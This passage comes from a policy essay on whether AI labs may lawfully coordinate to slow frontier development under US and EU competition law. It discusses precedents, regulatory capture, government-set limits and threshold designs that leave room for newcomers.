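The most relevant precedent also concerned safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already chosen competition, so engineers could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. The subscribers likewise say that rivals may not decide among themselves that competition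 is "too dangerous".

Even under the rule of reason, labs would have to show a benefit to competition and not just to public safety. A common safety test might qualify, since it would help customers compare models. Making customers wait another five months for a better model would be harder to justify on those grounds. The labs could argue that people will buy more AI if they trust it, but each lab could try to earn that trust on its own.

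Winning in an American court would not protect the labs elsewhere. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. They had not fixed prices, and the Commission punished them purely for holding back a technology. The AI labs would argue that their case differs because they are delaying a dangerous product rather than a safer one, but European law prohibits agreements that limit technical development in general.

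### Sharing facts and agreeing on dates

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection from antitrust liability. It requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research, and companies that notify the government in time face ordinary damages instead of triple damages. Anthropic and Google could use it for a joint study of how to detect deception in AI models. But the protection generally does not extend to agreements that restrict what each member researches on its own, as a pacing agreement would.

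In a 2014 policy statement, the Department of Justice and the FTC said that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks, such as how to recognise an attack and defend against it. According to a legal note on Mondaq, the statement did not cover information about prices, output, costs or strategic plans. The statement would be a good model for sharing information about flaws in AI, but it would not settle whether labs may coordinate the pace of development.

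AI companies can improve their products by sharing safety information, but promising each other to delay a release removes some of the pressure to improve them. Suppose Anthropic tells Google that a certain series of questions makes models explain how to build a weapon. Google can fix its own model, and both companies still have every reason to outdo each other. If Anthropic instead promises Google that it won't release its next model before June, Google no longer needs to rush its own model out in March, and customers of both companies wait longer.

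| What the labs do | Likely treatment under American law |
|---|---|
| Ask Congress together for limits on AI | Lawful, even if the limits would hurt smaller rivals |
| Share facts about attacks and flaws | Usually lawful |
| Carry out joint safety research | Courts weigh the benefits and harms |
| Agree on a common safety test | Courts usually weigh the benefits and harms |
| Agree on release dates or training compute | At serious risk of being illegal per se |
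| Obey a limit that Congress sets | Lawful |

Even a common safety test can be a cover for a cartel. In 1980 makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited people to attend a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association and vote against allowing plastic pipes, and won by four votes. The Supreme Court later refused the manufacturers immunity from antitrust law, even though many local governments routinely adopted the association's standards. OpenAI could similarly favour a test that its own models pass easily.

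### Whether the labs need an exemption

The companies reasonably want to know in advance what is legal. If 20 million subscribers could each show that they had lost a dollar a month for a year, the labs would owe $240 million, or $720 million after tripling. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a lab to skip even a harmless meeting. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A month earlier, Amodei had requested a much narrower waiver for safety conversations.

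Current and former officials mostly think existing law is enough. The Mondaq note quotes Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, who says the law already deals with dangerous products and makes no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says companies can make safe products without coordinating, and the law allows legitimate cooperation on safety anyway. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, has offered to meet any lab with a concern. The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance, and it can also review a specific plan and say whether it would challenge it.

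Most of the antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One objected to letting agencies weigh competition against safety, arguing that they lack the expertise and would soon have to consider many other social goals.

Khan and Kanter are convincing about shared facts and joint research, but less so about a slowdown. Kanter assumes each lab can be careful on its own, but senior staff from several labs said in July that competitive pressure was too strong for that, and OpenAI says its September pause was costly. If they are right, the law allows other kinds of cooperation but not an agreed slowdown, which would reduce the danger most. Guidance would not solve this, because it covers only what the federal agencies will do, and private plaintiffs could still sue.

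That does not mean the labs should get their exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse" and want structured safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Following the precautions recommended in the Mondaq note, labs would define the subject of such talks narrowly, keep commercial secrets out of them and make their own decisions afterwards. A government lawyer in the room could stop a discussion of flaws from turning into one about release dates. Supervised talks would make sharing facts safer, but they would not permit the labs to agree to slow down.

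### The charge of regulatory capture

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, suspects the labs of wanting protection from competitors. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had made a similar charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of harming start-ups and of using fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

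The economic argument is that fixed compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose that evaluators, audits and lawyers cost $20 million a year for any company that trains a powerful model. A company with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million in revenue would spend half. Even if large companies proposed a safety rule sincerely, it could therefore drive their smaller competitors out of the market.

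Lawfare, a website on law and security, notes that a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly calls for sparing smaller companies that are not at the frontier. This partly answers the concern about a cartel, because Anthropic would presumably bear the full cost of rules that applied only to frontier developers.

Amodei's plan to pace AI development is openly meant to preserve some advantages. He writes that labs could gain time for safety without "sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and prevent unauthorised distillation. If leaders only slowed down, followers would catch up, which would reduce centralisation. But the gap might stay as wide if leaders also cut followers off from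 chips and from the models they learn from. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes a complaint in China Daily about a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". China Daily is owned by the Chinese state, but developers in other countries, such as Brazil, could make the same complaint.

### Limits set by governments

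If Congress limited AI development, the companies would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with one another. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), for instance, the Supreme Court allowed California to restrict raisin sales to keep prices up, although the growers could not have done so privately. Encouragement from officials does not give companies the same immunity. Oil companies that propped up petrol prices in the 1930s argued that the government had known about their scheme, but the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1940. The White House accord would therefore be a poor defence for labs that used their meetings to agree on a slowdown.

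Congress could also let the companies write the agreement under supervision. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors if the president finds a threat to national defence. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Officials attend the meetings, the agreement expires after five years, and companies that follow it have a defence against antitrust suits. In 2020 the government used this law to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. A pacing agreement might fit the same procedure, but President Trump would have to make the finding, and he has called the threat a hoax.

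By November Amodei was asking for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes one with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei regards these as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules. Without a broad override, states could be stricter than Congress, but small developers might have to comply with many sets of rules, which again raises the problem of fixed costs.

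Unlike an American law, a treaty could bind Chinese developers, through Chinese law, so that American labs would not fall behind by obeying. It could also commit governments to adjust their own competition rules, since an exemption from Congress would not stop the European Commission or Brazil's competition authority from prosecuting. Each company would then be legally required to obey the treaty's compute cap, and no lab would need to ask another about its plans.

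Legal limits can still protect incumbents, sometimes better than a cartel could. From 1938 the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. A Senate inquiry in the 1970s found that since 1950 the board had received 79 applications from companies wanting to start scheduled domestic airlines and had approved none. Members that cheat and newcomers that charge less can undermine a private cartel. The airlines had a government agency to control both, and none of this violated the Sherman Act. A body that licensed large training runs could similarly end up protecting Google from a new Indian lab, especially if most of its experts came from the existing labs.

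### Rules that leave room for newcomers

A threshold can exempt small developers, but lawmakers have to choose what it measures. If it depended on revenue, a lab with no products and $5 billion from investors could train a dangerous model without oversight. A compute threshold would cover that lab and exempt most start-ups. But regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold as training methods improved, which would gradually bring smaller companies under the rules.

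Any sharp threshold also imposes new duties on a company just as it becomes a serious competitor. Duties that increased in stages would soften this effect. Governments could also pay for evaluators with a levy on revenue. At a rate of 0.05%, a company with $40 billion in revenue would pay $20 million and a start-up with $40 million would pay $20,000.

The best practical way to distinguish pacing from a cartel is probably to have independent evaluators check whether labs are using the extra time for safety work. Evaluators could also check whether a lab was keeping a much stronger model for its own use, as Musk's version of pacing would allow. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, auditors may be less independent, because a strict one may lose its clients.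 A government agency could assign auditors instead, and newcomers would then face the same tests as everyone else.

Evaluators could also become a channel for collusion. If the same team worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, it would know when each planned to release its next model, and a careless remark could give one lab information about the other that it would otherwise need a secret meeting to get. Evaluators would need to report to the government and keep each lab's plans from the others.

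Expiry dates would make it harder for a temporary safety measure to become permanent protection from competition. If a limit lapsed unless lawmakers renewed it every two years, the labs would have to show each time that the danger still justified it, and newcomers could object. But labs might prepare to race when the limit ended, as they might with any fixed end date. A treaty could reduce that risk by making the duty to regulate frontier AI permanent while each numerical limit expired on its own date.
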